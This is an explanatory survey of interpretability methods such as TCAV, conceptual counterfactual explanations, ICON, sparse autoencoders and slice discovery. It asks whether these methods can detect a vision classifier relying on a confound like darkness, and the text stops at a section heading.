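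These sums cover only three units per class, so they don't prove that the network would have been right without the "candles" unit. The paper numbers the jack-o'-lantern units 2, 4 and 8, and the traffic-light units 1, 2 and 4. If these numbers are ranks by contribution, which would fit the products, the unit that contributed most to "jack-o'-lantern" is missing from the list. Removing the "candles" unit would correct the error only if "jack-o'-lantern" led by less than 0.17 across all 2,048 units, but the paper doesn't give the full scores.

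### From "candles" to "darkness"

A network's units don't come with names, so Leemann and colleagues used descriptions from an automatic method. *Coherence Evaluation of Visual Concepts with Objects and Language* (Leemann, 2022) had introduced this method to assign words to visual concepts and rate how meaningful those concepts are. In a user study, its ratings agreed closely with people's.

The method described the unit as "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires". Leemann and colleagues noticed that the unit was active for very dark pictures, and renamed it "darkness" in the paper's main figure. The name is plausible, since people mostly photograph candles in dark rooms, but it is a human judgement and could be wrong. The unit might instead respond to a small bright light in dark surroundings, which would fit candles, lit jack-o'-lanterns and traffic lights at night equally well. In that case,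 a dark picture without any lamp or flame would not activate it, and someone looking for other errors caused by darkness would be looking for the wrong feature.

The automatic ratings don't settle such questions. The unit described as "batting helmet, patella, spinal column, hindquarter, passenger car" scored 2.09, and the one described as "stoplight, traffic light, traffic, boulevard, transportation system" scored 2.04, though most people would find the second description far more coherent.

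### A direction for darkness

One can construct a direction that represents darkness instead of looking for a unit that does. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vectors that Yan and colleagues used to correct their skin-cancer network. To make one for darkness, a person trains a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of dark pictures from those of random ones at a chosen layer. The vector is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the dark pictures. The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and 30 per concept were sometimes enough.

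The vector shows how the network represents darkness, but not whether darkness affects its answers. To find out, Kim and colleagues calculate how a class's score changes when the embedding moves slightly in the vector's direction. Let *f*(*x*) be the embedding of picture *x*, *h_k* the function that computes the score for class *k* from it, and *v* the vector, scaled to length 1. The picture's sensitivity to the concept is then:

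*S*(*x*) = ∇*h_k*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

If *S*(*x*) is positive, a small step towards darkness raises the class score. The TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score is the share of a class's pictures for which *S*(*x*) is positive. If the TCAV score for darkness and "jack-o'-lantern" is 0.9, a small step towards darkness would raise the "jack-o'-lantern" class score for 90% of jack-o'-lantern pictures.

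Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. They accept a concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5, after correcting for testing several hypotheses. This test removed some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras.

TCAV was tested on four networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers from pictures with captions, each with a different share of wrong captions. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed whether they relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores for the two classes reported, cabs and cucumbers, closely matched these results. When 50 people used heat maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give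 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

Kim and colleagues also used TCAV to examine a common error in a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The network often classified mild cases as the next grade up. The TCAV score for a type of aneurysm typical of that higher grade was fairly high for mild cases too, which may explain the errors.

TCAV is less suited to explaining why a network misclassified a particular traffic light. It describes a whole class and counts only whether the sensitivity is positive, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. It is especially uninformative at the last layer before the class scores. The gradient ∇*h_k* there is the class's list of weights, which is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. If the "candles" unit served as the concept, the score would be 1 for both "jack-o'-lantern"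 and "traffic light", because both weights are positive. The scores would not show the difference between the weights, which caused the error.

It is also hard to be sure that a vector represents the intended property. To check, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting other pictures by how well they match the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because the pictures used to train the vector showed suits and ties. A vector for darkness trained on night-time streets might similarly favour pictures of streets.

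### Which change would correct the error?

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, by Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), adapts concept activation vectors to individual errors. The method, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), looks for a small set of concepts whose addition or removal would correct the network's prediction. It adds or removes them in the image's embedding, without creating a new image.

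The first step is to assemble a library of concepts. Abid and colleagues chose 170, including objects (mirror), settings (snow), textures (stripes) and image qualities (blurriness). For each concept, they collected 100 pictures with it and 100 without it, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets using their embeddings from the last layer before the class scores. They kept the 168 concepts whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on held-out pictures, dropping only "mouse" and "awning".

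Each concept's vector is then scaled so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept seen in the pictures used to learn it. Let *e* be the embedding of the misclassified picture, *c_i* the scaled vector of concept *i*, *w_i* the amount to add, and *t* the part of the network that turns embeddings into predictions. An algorithm looks for the amounts that minimise:

loss(*y*, *t*(*e* + Σ*w_i c_i*)) + 0.1 · Σ|*w_i*| + 0.01 · |*w*|₂

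The first term is the network's usual loss for the correct class *y*. The second term penalizes every change, which keeps most amounts at zero and the explanation short. The third term is a weaker penalty on the overall size of the change.

The amounts also have limits, which Abid and colleagues call validity constraints. If the concept's linear classifier detects the concept in the picture, the algorithm cannot add more of it, and if the concept is absent, the algorithm cannot remove any. The amount also cannot exceed the largest seen in the example pictures. After every step, the algorithm resets any amount that has crossed a limit to that limit. Explaining one error takes less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor.

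The final amounts are the concept scores. A large positive score means that adding the concept would help the network classify the picture correctly, and a large negative score means that removing it would help. If darkness is in the library and confounds the network, a misclassified photo of a traffic light at night should get a negative score for darkness, and a misclassified photo of a jack-o'-lantern in daylight should get a positive one.

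In the worked example, the darkness score is much larger in magnitude than the change needed to correct the error. When the classifier reads the shape of a dark traffic light correctly, its log-odds for "traffic light" are 1.73 − 2.20 = −0.47 (−0.46 before rounding), and going from dark to bright adds 4.39. Suppose that one unit of darkness corresponds to this whole change. Removing about a tenth of a unit is enough to correct the error. But the loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident, so the algorithm removes more darkness until the reduction in loss no longer outweighs the penalties. It stops at a score of about −0.9, where the probability of "traffic light" is about 97%.

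A concept can also score zero even though it contributed to the error. Suppose that the library includes redness, and that removing a unit of it would add 2 to the log-odds, enough to correct the error by itself. Once the algorithm has removed most of the darkness, removing redness would reduce the loss by only about 0.05 per unit. This is less than the penalty of 0.1, so redness gets a score of zero.

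### Tests with planted confounds

To test CCE on known confounds, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to tell cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants apart. For each network, they chose one class and made sure all its training pictures contained a particular concept. In one case, every dog was in snow. They used 750 pictures per network and trained only the final layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet.

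The networks learned to rely on the planted concepts, though to different degrees. The one trained on dogs in snow correctly classified 76% of dogs in snow and only 12% of other dogs. For elephants next to buildings, the figures were 82% and 72%.

For each network, Abid and colleagues took 50 pictures of the affected class that lacked the planted concept and were misclassified, and checked whether that concept was among the three that best explained each error.

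| Method | Errors for which the planted concept was in the top three |
|---|---|
| CCE | 95% |
| CCE, testing each concept separately | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% |
| Three random concepts | 2% |
| Sensitivity *S*(*x*) from TCAV | 0.3% |

CCE found the planted concept in at least 90% of cases for 17 of the 20 networks. It did worst for dogs on grass (70%) and on sand (76%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. Abid and colleagues had to write their own version of CoCoX because the original code was unavailable, and they point out that TCAV's sensitivity was not designed to explain single pictures.

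Testing all concepts together worked only slightly better than testing them separately. Most of the difference came from one network, trained on dogs with chairs, for which the joint version found the concept in 98% of cases and the separate version in 36%. The separate version did better for seven networks. But the joint version can also enforce the validity constraints. When Abid and colleagues trained a network on dogs either in water or on a bed, the separate version explained errors by the absence of both, even for a dog that was already in water. The constraints lowered the score for water in that picture.

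They also trained a control network on randomly chosen pictures, with no planted confound. For 17 of the 20 combinations, CCE never identified the concept in question as an explanation for the control's errors. But it identified water for 66% of the misclassified birds, and horses for 50% of the misclassified dogs. The control may have learned real associations from its pictures or from ImageNet, or these may be false alarms. Either way, a high score for a concept does not prove that there is a confound.

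The conditions in this test were favourable, because every picture of the affected class showed the confound and the library contained the right concept. In another test, Abid and colleagues varied the share of the class's training pictures that showed the confound. CCE identified the confound in most scenarios once that share reached about 20%. They also adapted the method to explain a batch of errors with a single set of scores, which could show whether a network's errors on night-time pictures have a common cause.

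### Image quality and medical pictures

Abid and colleagues tested changes to the colour of the whole picture, though none of their planted confounds was a lighting condition. They took 25 photographs of Granny Smith apples, a class whose ImageNet pictures are always in colour, and gradually turned them grey. In the example they show, the network became less confident in the right answer as the colour faded and eventually classified the apple as a mortar. In most of the pictures, the CCE score for greenness rose as the apples turned grey, meaning that the suggested correction increasingly involved adding green. Redness likewise explained the errors on a robin and a strawberry that had lost their red.

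This shows that concept scores can detect a property that has no fixed location. But the error was due to degradation rather than confounding, because a Granny Smith apple really is green and greying the picture removed that useful information.

The medical tests also mix the two problems. Abid and colleagues trained a network to recognise 114 skin conditions, with an overall accuracy of 20%, and added eight concepts to the library, including brightness, contrast, dark skin and several kinds of blur. When the network misclassified allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin, dark skin had one of the three most negative CCE scores in 23 of 24 cases. Only 24 of the 420 training pictures of this condition (6%) showed dark skin, compared with about 14% of the whole dataset. The network could therefore have learned that dark skin is evidence against the condition, but it also had few examples of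 what the condition looks like on dark skin.

For another picture, CCE gave blur a negative score, which suggests that degradation caused the error. Blur and dark skin get the same kind of score, so the score alone doesn't show which kind of problem is present. If darkness gets a large negative score for a photo of a traffic light at night, the darkness might have misled the network or hidden the shape of the traffic light. Telling these apart still requires testing each class under each lighting condition.

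In the second medical test, Abid and colleagues used a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and was trained only on frontal views. They selected 150 side views from another hospital that the network had misclassified, and the concept "lateral view" received the most negative score in all 150. A dermatologist and a cardiologist helped check whether the explanations made clinical sense. But the result would be more convincing if it included side views that the network had classified correctly, since these might have received the same score. The network also couldn't have learned to associate side views with either answer, because its training data contained none.

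CCE sometimes also gave high scores to irrelevant concepts, such as water or ashcans for a skin picture. Abid and colleagues suggest that the vectors for these concepts may resemble relevant textures for which the library has no concept, and that users can easily ignore the irrelevant concepts. An ashcan is easy to dismiss in a picture of a rash, but irrelevant concepts would be harder to identify in a picture of a street at night, where lamps, headlights and fences are all plausible.

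### Concepts that are only correlated

A method can also identify the wrong concept because that concept usually occurs together with the right one. Suppose a network recognises jack-o'-lanterns and traffic lights perfectly by shape, and its embedding encodes only the class. If 90% of the jack-o'-lanterns and 10% of the traffic lights are dark, a linear classifier can still predict darkness from the embedding with 90% accuracy. A concept activation vector for darkness learned from these pictures would point from "traffic light" to "jack-o'-lantern". Moving along it would raise the "jack-o'-lantern" score, although the network does not use darkness.

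Choosing the example pictures carefully can reduce this problem. The dark and bright examples could show the same mix of subjects, or software could create them in pairs by darkening each picture. Abid and colleagues used this method to make their concepts for brightness, contrast and blur in skin images, with only 25 pairs for each concept. However, a digitally darkened picture is not the same as a photograph taken at night.

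*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by testing all the candidate concepts together. The method measures how much of the variation in a layer's embeddings each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the correct label (the outcome). It needs test pictures labelled for every concept, and works in two steps.

The first step uses partial least squares, a standard statistical technique. It finds a weighted combination of the concepts and the outcome, and a weighted combination of the embedding's units, that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what this pair accounts for and looks for the next pair, until a new one would add less than 1% of what the two sides share. The share of the layer's variance that the concepts explain through pair *i* is:

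‖*γ_i*‖² · Var(*h_i*) · *R_i*² / Var(*H*)

Here *H* is the layer's embeddings, *h_i* is the combination of units, *γ_i* measures how strongly each unit varies with *h_i*, and *R_i*² is the proportion of the variance in *h_i* that the concepts and outcome explain. These shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

The second step divides each pair's share among the individual concepts. It ranks them by their weight in the combination and adds them to a regression one at a time, so each receives credit only for the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. In the example of the network that ignores darkness, darkness and class have a correlation of 0.8, so darkness alone would seem to explain 0.8² = 64% of the variance. ICON adds class first, and because class explains all the variance, darkness receives no credit.

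To test this, Rane and colleagues inserted a picture of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. They trained ten networks, with the lens in anywhere from 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures. The more often the lens had appeared in training, the more importance ICON assigned to it, from about 0% to 43% of the total importance of all the concepts and classes at the network's output.

The network trained on pictures without the lens was then tested on pictures in which the lens was correlated with melanoma. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON never assigned the lens more than 1% in the last two layers. A linear probe, which measures how well a linear classifier can read a concept from the embedding, assigned it up to 12%. Scores based on concept activation vectors also stayed high.

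The early layers of this network still encoded the lens because it was in the pictures, but the later layers filtered it out. In a network that had learned to use the lens, it remained important up to the output. The same comparison would make sense for darkness. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could read simple concepts, such as colour, accurately from every layer they tested. If darkness behaves similarly, finding it in an embedding is weak evidence that the network uses it, and it is more useful to check whether darkness still makes a difference close to the output.

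ICON is not exact, even on simulated pictures where the right answer is known. Rane and colleagues measured its error on such pictures on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. In the last layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a simpler regression method did slightly better (0.14, against 0.15 for ICON).

Giving shared variance to the strongest concept reduces false alarms, but it can hide a real confound. Suppose a network's score is the class plus half of the darkness, with both coded as −1 or 1. If 90% of the jack-o'-lanterns and 10% of the traffic lights in the test are dark, ICON would assign 96% of the variance to the class and 4% to darkness. If darkness is equally common in both classes, ICON would assign 20% to darkness. When ICON detected the lens in the experiment above, only 10% of the melanoma pictures in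 the test contained it. An audit for darkness should therefore also use a set of pictures in which darkness and class are weakly associated or unrelated.

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to brain scans, where the true cue was unknown. One network identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy (chance was 50%), and according to ICON, its output depended mainly on the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports ICON's explanation, and similar retraining could be done for darkness.

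A second network estimated people's age from scans. Among the concepts other than age, the linear probe ranked employment status highest, followed by sex. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the output to age and almost none to employment status or sex. A statistical test found three concepts that affected the estimate beyond age, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. The test did not confirm an effect of employment status or sex.

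### Concepts missing from the library

CCE and ICON can only identify concepts that are in the concept library. Abid and colleagues' general library includes "blackness", "blurriness", "headlight" and "lamp", but not "darkness". "Blackness" might serve as a substitute, but a picture of a black cat in sunlight is not dark in the way that a picture of a traffic light at night is.

To see what happens when the right concept is missing, Abid and colleagues removed the planted concept from the library and ran CCE again. These were the five concepts with the best average rank for some of the networks:

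| Planted confound | Best-ranked concepts without it |
|---|---|
| Dogs on beds | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dogs in snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Birds near water | Bird, airplane, coach, sand, mountain |
| Bears with chairs | Food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |

The substitutes tend to be objects that often appear with the missing concept, and Abid and colleagues see them as hints towards it. This is fair for beds, but few people would guess snow from "car, minibike, headlight". If darkness were missing, the list might include lamps and headlights, and someone could conclude that the network had confused one kind of lamp with another.

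ICON measures how much of the variance none of the concepts explains, which at least warns users that concepts may be missing from the library. For the age network, about 22% of the output was unexplained, even with 30 concepts and the person's actual age. But Rane and colleagues point out that the unexplained share could also come from concepts that the network encodes in a way that a linear method can't capture. ICON doesn't separate these two sources. A large unexplained share is a reason to add more concepts or to search the embedding without a library, but it doesn't show what is missing.

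## Can a confound be found when nobody has thought to look for it?

CCE and ICON can identify darkness only if someone has put it in the concept library. Two kinds of search don't need a library. One breaks the network's embeddings into candidate concepts and picks out the suspicious ones. The other groups similar pictures that the network got wrong and looks for what each group has in common.

Both have found cues that nobody had named in advance. But their published tests cover objects, backgrounds, colours and facial features, not lighting. A person also usually still has to recognise the cue in a set of example pictures.

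### Candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder

A single unit of an embedding often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the unit hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each embedding using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each of these units represents one concept.

*BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) describes a common design for a sparse autoencoder. An encoder multiplies an embedding of *d* numbers by a matrix to produce a longer list of *d* × *e* numbers, where *e* is the expansion factor. The software keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder multiplies this sparse list by a second matrix to reconstruct the original embedding. Training adjusts both matrices to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. With *e* = 8 and *k* = 32, for example,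 a ResNet-50 embedding of 2,048 numbers would become 32 active units out of 16,384. Each unit has its own direction in the embedding space, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active units' directions.

Researchers name a unit by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what those inputs share. Nandigramwar and colleagues did this for Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes both text and images, using the 64 strongest examples for each unit. Some units responded to animals or parts of objects, and one responded to hands. The hand unit was often active when the detector reported a knife or a mobile phone, even if the object was absent or hard to see. This suggests that the detector uses hands as a shortcut, but does not prove it, because hands and phones also appear together in ordinary pictures.

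They report no test on lighting. Their examples were also boxes around single objects, which makes properties of the whole scene harder to notice. In a classifier of whole pictures, a unit that responds to darkness should be easy to recognise, because the pictures that activate it most strongly would all be dark. But someone would have to find it among thousands of others and then work out whether it does harm.

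### Concepts that would correct the errors

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, rank the candidates automatically. They need a set of pictures with class labels, which they call the audit set, but no labels for backgrounds or other possible confounds. They obtain the concepts by non-negative matrix factorization, an older technique than the sparse autoencoder. The method has four steps:

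1. For each class, they take the pictures that the network assigned to it, cut them into patches and compute the patches' embeddings. They approximate the table of embeddings *A* by a product *UW*ᵀ in which neither *U* nor *W* has negative entries. Each column of *W* is a concept, and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each patch.
2. For each misclassified picture with embedding *a*, they compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label and take one step that reduces the loss: *a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*. This changes the embedding but not the network. (Here *d* is the size of the step.)
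3. They express *a* and *a*′ in terms of the concepts and record which concepts the step switched on or off.
4. They give each concept the score *S* = ½(*E*_FN + *E*_FP). *E*_FN is the share of the class's missed pictures in which the step switched the concept on, minus the share in which it switched it off. *E*_FP is the share of pictures wrongly assigned to the class in which the step switched the concept off, minus the share in which it switched it on.

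In the worked example, the classifier that follows darkness misses the bright jack-o'-lanterns, which adding darkness would correct, and mistakes the dark traffic lights for jack-o'-lanterns, which removing darkness would correct. Darkness can therefore score up to 1. The shape of a jack-o'-lantern is already active in 85% of the missed pictures and absent from 85% of the wrongly assigned ones. It can be added to only 15% of the former and removed from only 15% of the latter, so it can score at most 0.15.

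Vitry and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which a cue correlated at 0.95 with the class during training. Waterbirds consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CelebA contains celebrity faces, which the network had to classify as blond or not blond, with gender as the misleading cue. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits with misleading colours.

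On Waterbirds, concepts scoring above 0.55 reliably matched backgrounds. An automatic labelling program gave one common land-bird concept words such as "bamboo", and one common water-bird concept "wave" and "sea". Vitry and colleagues then removed all concepts above this threshold from each test picture's embedding, rescaled the result to the embedding's original length, and passed it to the final layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random concepts.

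| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy of the original network | Without the flagged concepts | Without random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST, audit set with the same colour association | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Colored MNIST, audit set with no colour association | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Colored MNIST, audit set with a different colour association | 31.2% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

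The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are substantial for a method that neither retrains the network nor uses labels for the cue. Methods that retrain and use these labels reach 87% to 93% on Waterbirds, although with a larger network. On Colored MNIST, the method found the colours but removing them did not help. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network's concepts for colour and shape overlapped, so that removing one damaged the other.

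The scoring assumes that the network detects an object's defining features whenever they are present, which is doubtful for dark pictures. If a classifier relies only on shape and misreads it at night, every error involves a shape concept that is wrongly absent or wrongly active. The method would then flag shape, which is the evidence the classifier should use. Something similar may have happened with the networks that Vitry and colleagues trained on digits without a colour association. The method still flagged one or two concepts per network on average, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with another. A person looking at the example patches might notice that a flagged concept showed the object itself.

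None of the three datasets tests lighting. The closest result is a CelebA concept for "not blond" that appeared in only some of the networks. It responded to the colour and darkness of the background, and correlated moderately with the person being a man (0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1). This suggests that the method can pick up a dark background, but nobody had planted that cue, so the result can't be checked against a known answer.

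In every run on Colored MNIST, the method failed to flag a concept for the digit nine, which was mostly grey. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the network treated grey as the default and hardly encoded it. A network trained mostly on daytime pictures might treat daylight the same way, so the method could find a reliance on darkness but miss a reliance on daylight.

### Concepts that rarely occur with the class

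Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for confounds without using the network's errors. They study vision transformers, in which each layer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes every token. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the MLPs do. It turns each MLP's input into a few active concepts, then predicts the MLP's output from the concepts of that layer and all earlier ones. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, rewrites the embeddings of one layer.

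Once trained, the transcoder has fixed weights that connect concepts in different layers. Every concept has an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes active, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to later layers. The strength of the connection from concept *s* to a later concept *t* is the dot product of *t*'s encoder vector with the sum of *s*'s decoder vectors for the layers in between. Two concepts can have a strong connection but rarely be active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply the connection's strength by the share of cases in which both are active. They call the resulting network of concepts a global concept circuit.

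To check that these connections matter, they replaced the activations of the ten most strongly connected concepts for each of 50 random ImageNet classes with their averages. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It did not fall when they chose the concepts at random, and fell only to 48% when they ranked them by connection strength alone.

To search for confounds, they first find the concept with the most influence on a class's score. They then compare how strongly other concepts connect to it with how often they are active alongside it in pictures of that class from three collections. This gives three categories:

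| Connection to the class | Active together in pictures of the class | Interpretation by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Rarely | Spurious |
| Strong | Often | Causal |
| Weak | Often | Shared by several classes |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti as a spurious concept for freight cars and bird feeders as one for hummingbirds. Earlier work had found the same two associations, so they are probably real. But two classes are too few to show how often the method misses a confound or raises a false alarm.

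Chen and colleagues report no lighting test, and their categories are poorly suited to the original example. Most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns are dark, so a network that relies on darkness would have a strong connection between two concepts that are often active together, and the method would label darkness "causal". Combining three collections does not help, because the association is not specific to one of them. The method is better at finding a cue that a network weights too heavily than one that accompanies the class most of the time.

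The paper also describes a way to correct a CLIP-based classifier for Waterbirds. The researchers identified concepts that were active on only water backgrounds or only land backgrounds, and replaced each one's activation with its average. Accuracy on water birds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on land birds over land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with two kinds of sparse autoencoder reached only 53% and 56% on water birds over land. However, the correction required pictures sorted by background, so someone already had to know the confound.

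### Grouping the errors

The second kind of search starts with the pictures that the network got wrong. Researchers call a set of pictures with a shared property a slice, and the search for slices with many errors slice discovery. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error attribute by comparing error rates within a class:

*e*(*S*_(*y*, with attribute)) ≫ *e*(*S*_(*y*, without attribute))

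Here *e* is the error rate and *y* is the class. Darkness is an error attribute of traffic lights if the network misclassifies a far larger share of them at night than by day. Like a CCE score, an error attribute does not distinguish a confound from degradation.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a widely used three-step method. The first step is to embed each picture with CLIP or a similar network that also embeds text. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, so the classifier can remain a black box.

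The second step divides the pictures into groups with a mixture model. The model assumes that each picture belongs to one group, and that each group has a typical region of the embedding space, typical labels and typical predictions. For picture *i*, let *z_i* be the embedding, *y_i* the correct label and *ŷ_i* the prediction. An algorithm adjusts the groups *S_j* to maximise:

Σ_*i* log Σ_*j* P(*S_j*) · P(*z_i* | *S_j*) · P(*y_i* | *S_j*)^*γ* · P(*ŷ_i* | *S_j*)^*γ*

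If *γ* is 0, the grouping depends only on the embeddings, so each group contains pictures that look alike. As *γ* increases, the pictures in a group are also more likely to share the same kind of classifier error, such as labeling a traffic light a jack-o'-lantern.

The third step describes each group in words. The software averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then compares the difference with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and picks the best match. For a group of traffic lights at night, subtracting the average traffic light embedding should leave something close to the embedding of "night". The method can still miss a concept if the list has no suitable phrase for it, but adding a phrase takes much less effort than collecting example pictures.

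Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests in which they knew the correct slice, using everyday photographs, faces, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, while no earlier method found more than 23%. The slices were of three types: rare kinds of picture, pictures with many wrong labels, and pictures that broke a correlation between the class and something else. The last type is the one that matters for confounds, and on everyday photographs and faces, Domino did worse on it than a simple baseline that only sorts pictures by their correct and predicted classes.

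The worked example suggests why. If the classifier relies on darkness, the traffic lights it classifies as jack-o'-lanterns are exactly the dark ones. Sorting by label and prediction is enough to isolate them, and further clustering can only split them up. Someone still has to notice that they are all dark, and Domino's descriptions might help with that. On everyday photographs and faces, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 41% of the correlation slices and in the top ten for 55%.

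Photographs taken at night appear in the paper as an example of a rare slice, but Eyuboglu and colleagues report no test on lighting.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A group of errors is useful only if people can work out from it where the classifier fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The researchers trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs and made 60 groups of pictures of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. A third of the groups came from Domino, a third from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and a third were random samples of errors. Each student saw 20 pictures from each of 12 groups and wrote down what the network seemed to do badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

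The researchers then looked for other pictures that matched each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

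Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. About a quarter of the conclusions people drew from Domino's groups were still wrong.

People could not tell from the pictures which descriptions were correct. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues explain that because the methods look for errors, they may select the misclassified pictures of a certain kind and leave out similar ones that the network classified correctly. Twenty misclassified pictures of traffic lights at night would look like convincing evidence that darkness causes errors, even if the network had classified hundreds of similar pictures correctly.

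The students also interpreted the same groups differently. All three students who saw a group agreed on its description in only 25% of cases, and all three disagreed in 30%. The study did not include a planted confound, such as a lighting condition.

The obvious remedy is to check each description on new pictures, as the researchers did. Some participants asked to see more examples, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should look for pictures that contradict the user's idea. *GH-ESD* (2025) builds a check into its method for finding the errors of object detectors. It generates hypotheses about where a detector fails, uses a vision-language model to locate matching regions, and tests each hypothesis statistically. The paper also criticises existing benchmarks for relying on artificial correlations, such as those in Waterbirds and NICO++. NICO++ would still be a good starting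 point for lighting, because it includes dimly lit pictures for most of its classes.

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the user more control. The tool first shows which classes the network confuses, and how confidently. The user picks two classes, such as cats and dogs, and compares four sets of similar pictures: cats classified correctly, dogs classified correctly, cats mistaken for dogs, and dogs mistaken for cats. This lets the user check whether the correctly classified pictures share the suspected cue. The user then selects similar pieces of pictures, such as patches of grass, to define a concept. The tool estimates how much more strongly the concept is associated with one class than the other in the training data, and how much it influences the errors.

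The researchers tested ESCAPE with 22 people who had experience in machine learning or statistics. Half used ESCAPE, and half used a table of confusions and a list of pictures. The researchers had trained the network on pictures in which they had strengthened five associations.

| Planted association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cages with cats | 8 of 11 people | 2 of 11 |
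| Grass with dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| People with dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink objects with cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue with dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

ESCAPE made a large difference for cages and grass, but almost everyone missed the two associations that involved colour. Ahn and colleagues point out that these were also the weakest associations, so colour may not be the reason. They report no test on lighting. Darkness is also awkward to define by selecting pieces of pictures, because a user who selects dark pieces of road may end up with a concept for roads rather than darkness.

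### When the test contains no counterexamples

Methods that start from a classifier's errors cannot find a confound that has caused none. If every jack-o'-lantern is dark and every traffic light is bright, in both the training data and a test set from the same source, a classifier that relies on darkness makes no errors for these methods to group. Domino's formal description assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. As the association gets stronger, the classifier becomes more likely to rely on it, but such a test set contains fewer errors.

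A few counterexamples may not be enough either. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 pictures per class. If 2% of traffic-light photographs were taken at night, 50 of them would include one night photograph on average, with a 36% chance of including none. A single misclassified picture doesn't form a group, and most people would attribute it to bad luck.

*FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that these methods are limited by the data they receive, which may cover some conditions poorly and make it hard to isolate the cause of an error. It explores conditions actively instead, but does so for systems that generate pictures from text, where a new test case requires only a new prompt. Testing a classifier this way would require new pictures with known labels.

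Vitry and colleagues' method has the same weakness, even though it searches the embeddings, because it scores concepts on misclassified pictures. If there are too few errors, they recommend adding data from actual use or from targeted stress tests. Data from use is better for finding an unknown confound, since it may include traffic lights at night even if nobody asked for them, while someone must already have thought of darkness to design a stress test for it.

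Sparse autoencoders and the concept circuits of Chen and colleagues don't require examples of a classifier's errors, so they could in principle reveal that it relies on darkness before this causes any. But if every available picture of a jack-o'-lantern is dark, the pictures give no evidence that darkness isn't part of what makes something a jack-o'-lantern, so a person has to supply that knowledge.

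## Can darkness be told apart from the things that usually come with it?

A unit or concept vector that seems to represent darkness may instead represent streets, lamps or flames, because dark photographs often contain them. The "candles" unit in the traffic-light case raised this doubt. There is less evidence for separating two properties the more often they occur together.

Some methods can provably separate properties that usually occur together, without labels, if certain assumptions hold. Darkness violates most of these assumptions. Labelled examples help, but detectors trained on them often respond to a related property instead of darkness, so the choice of pictures matters a lot.

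### What it means to recover a property

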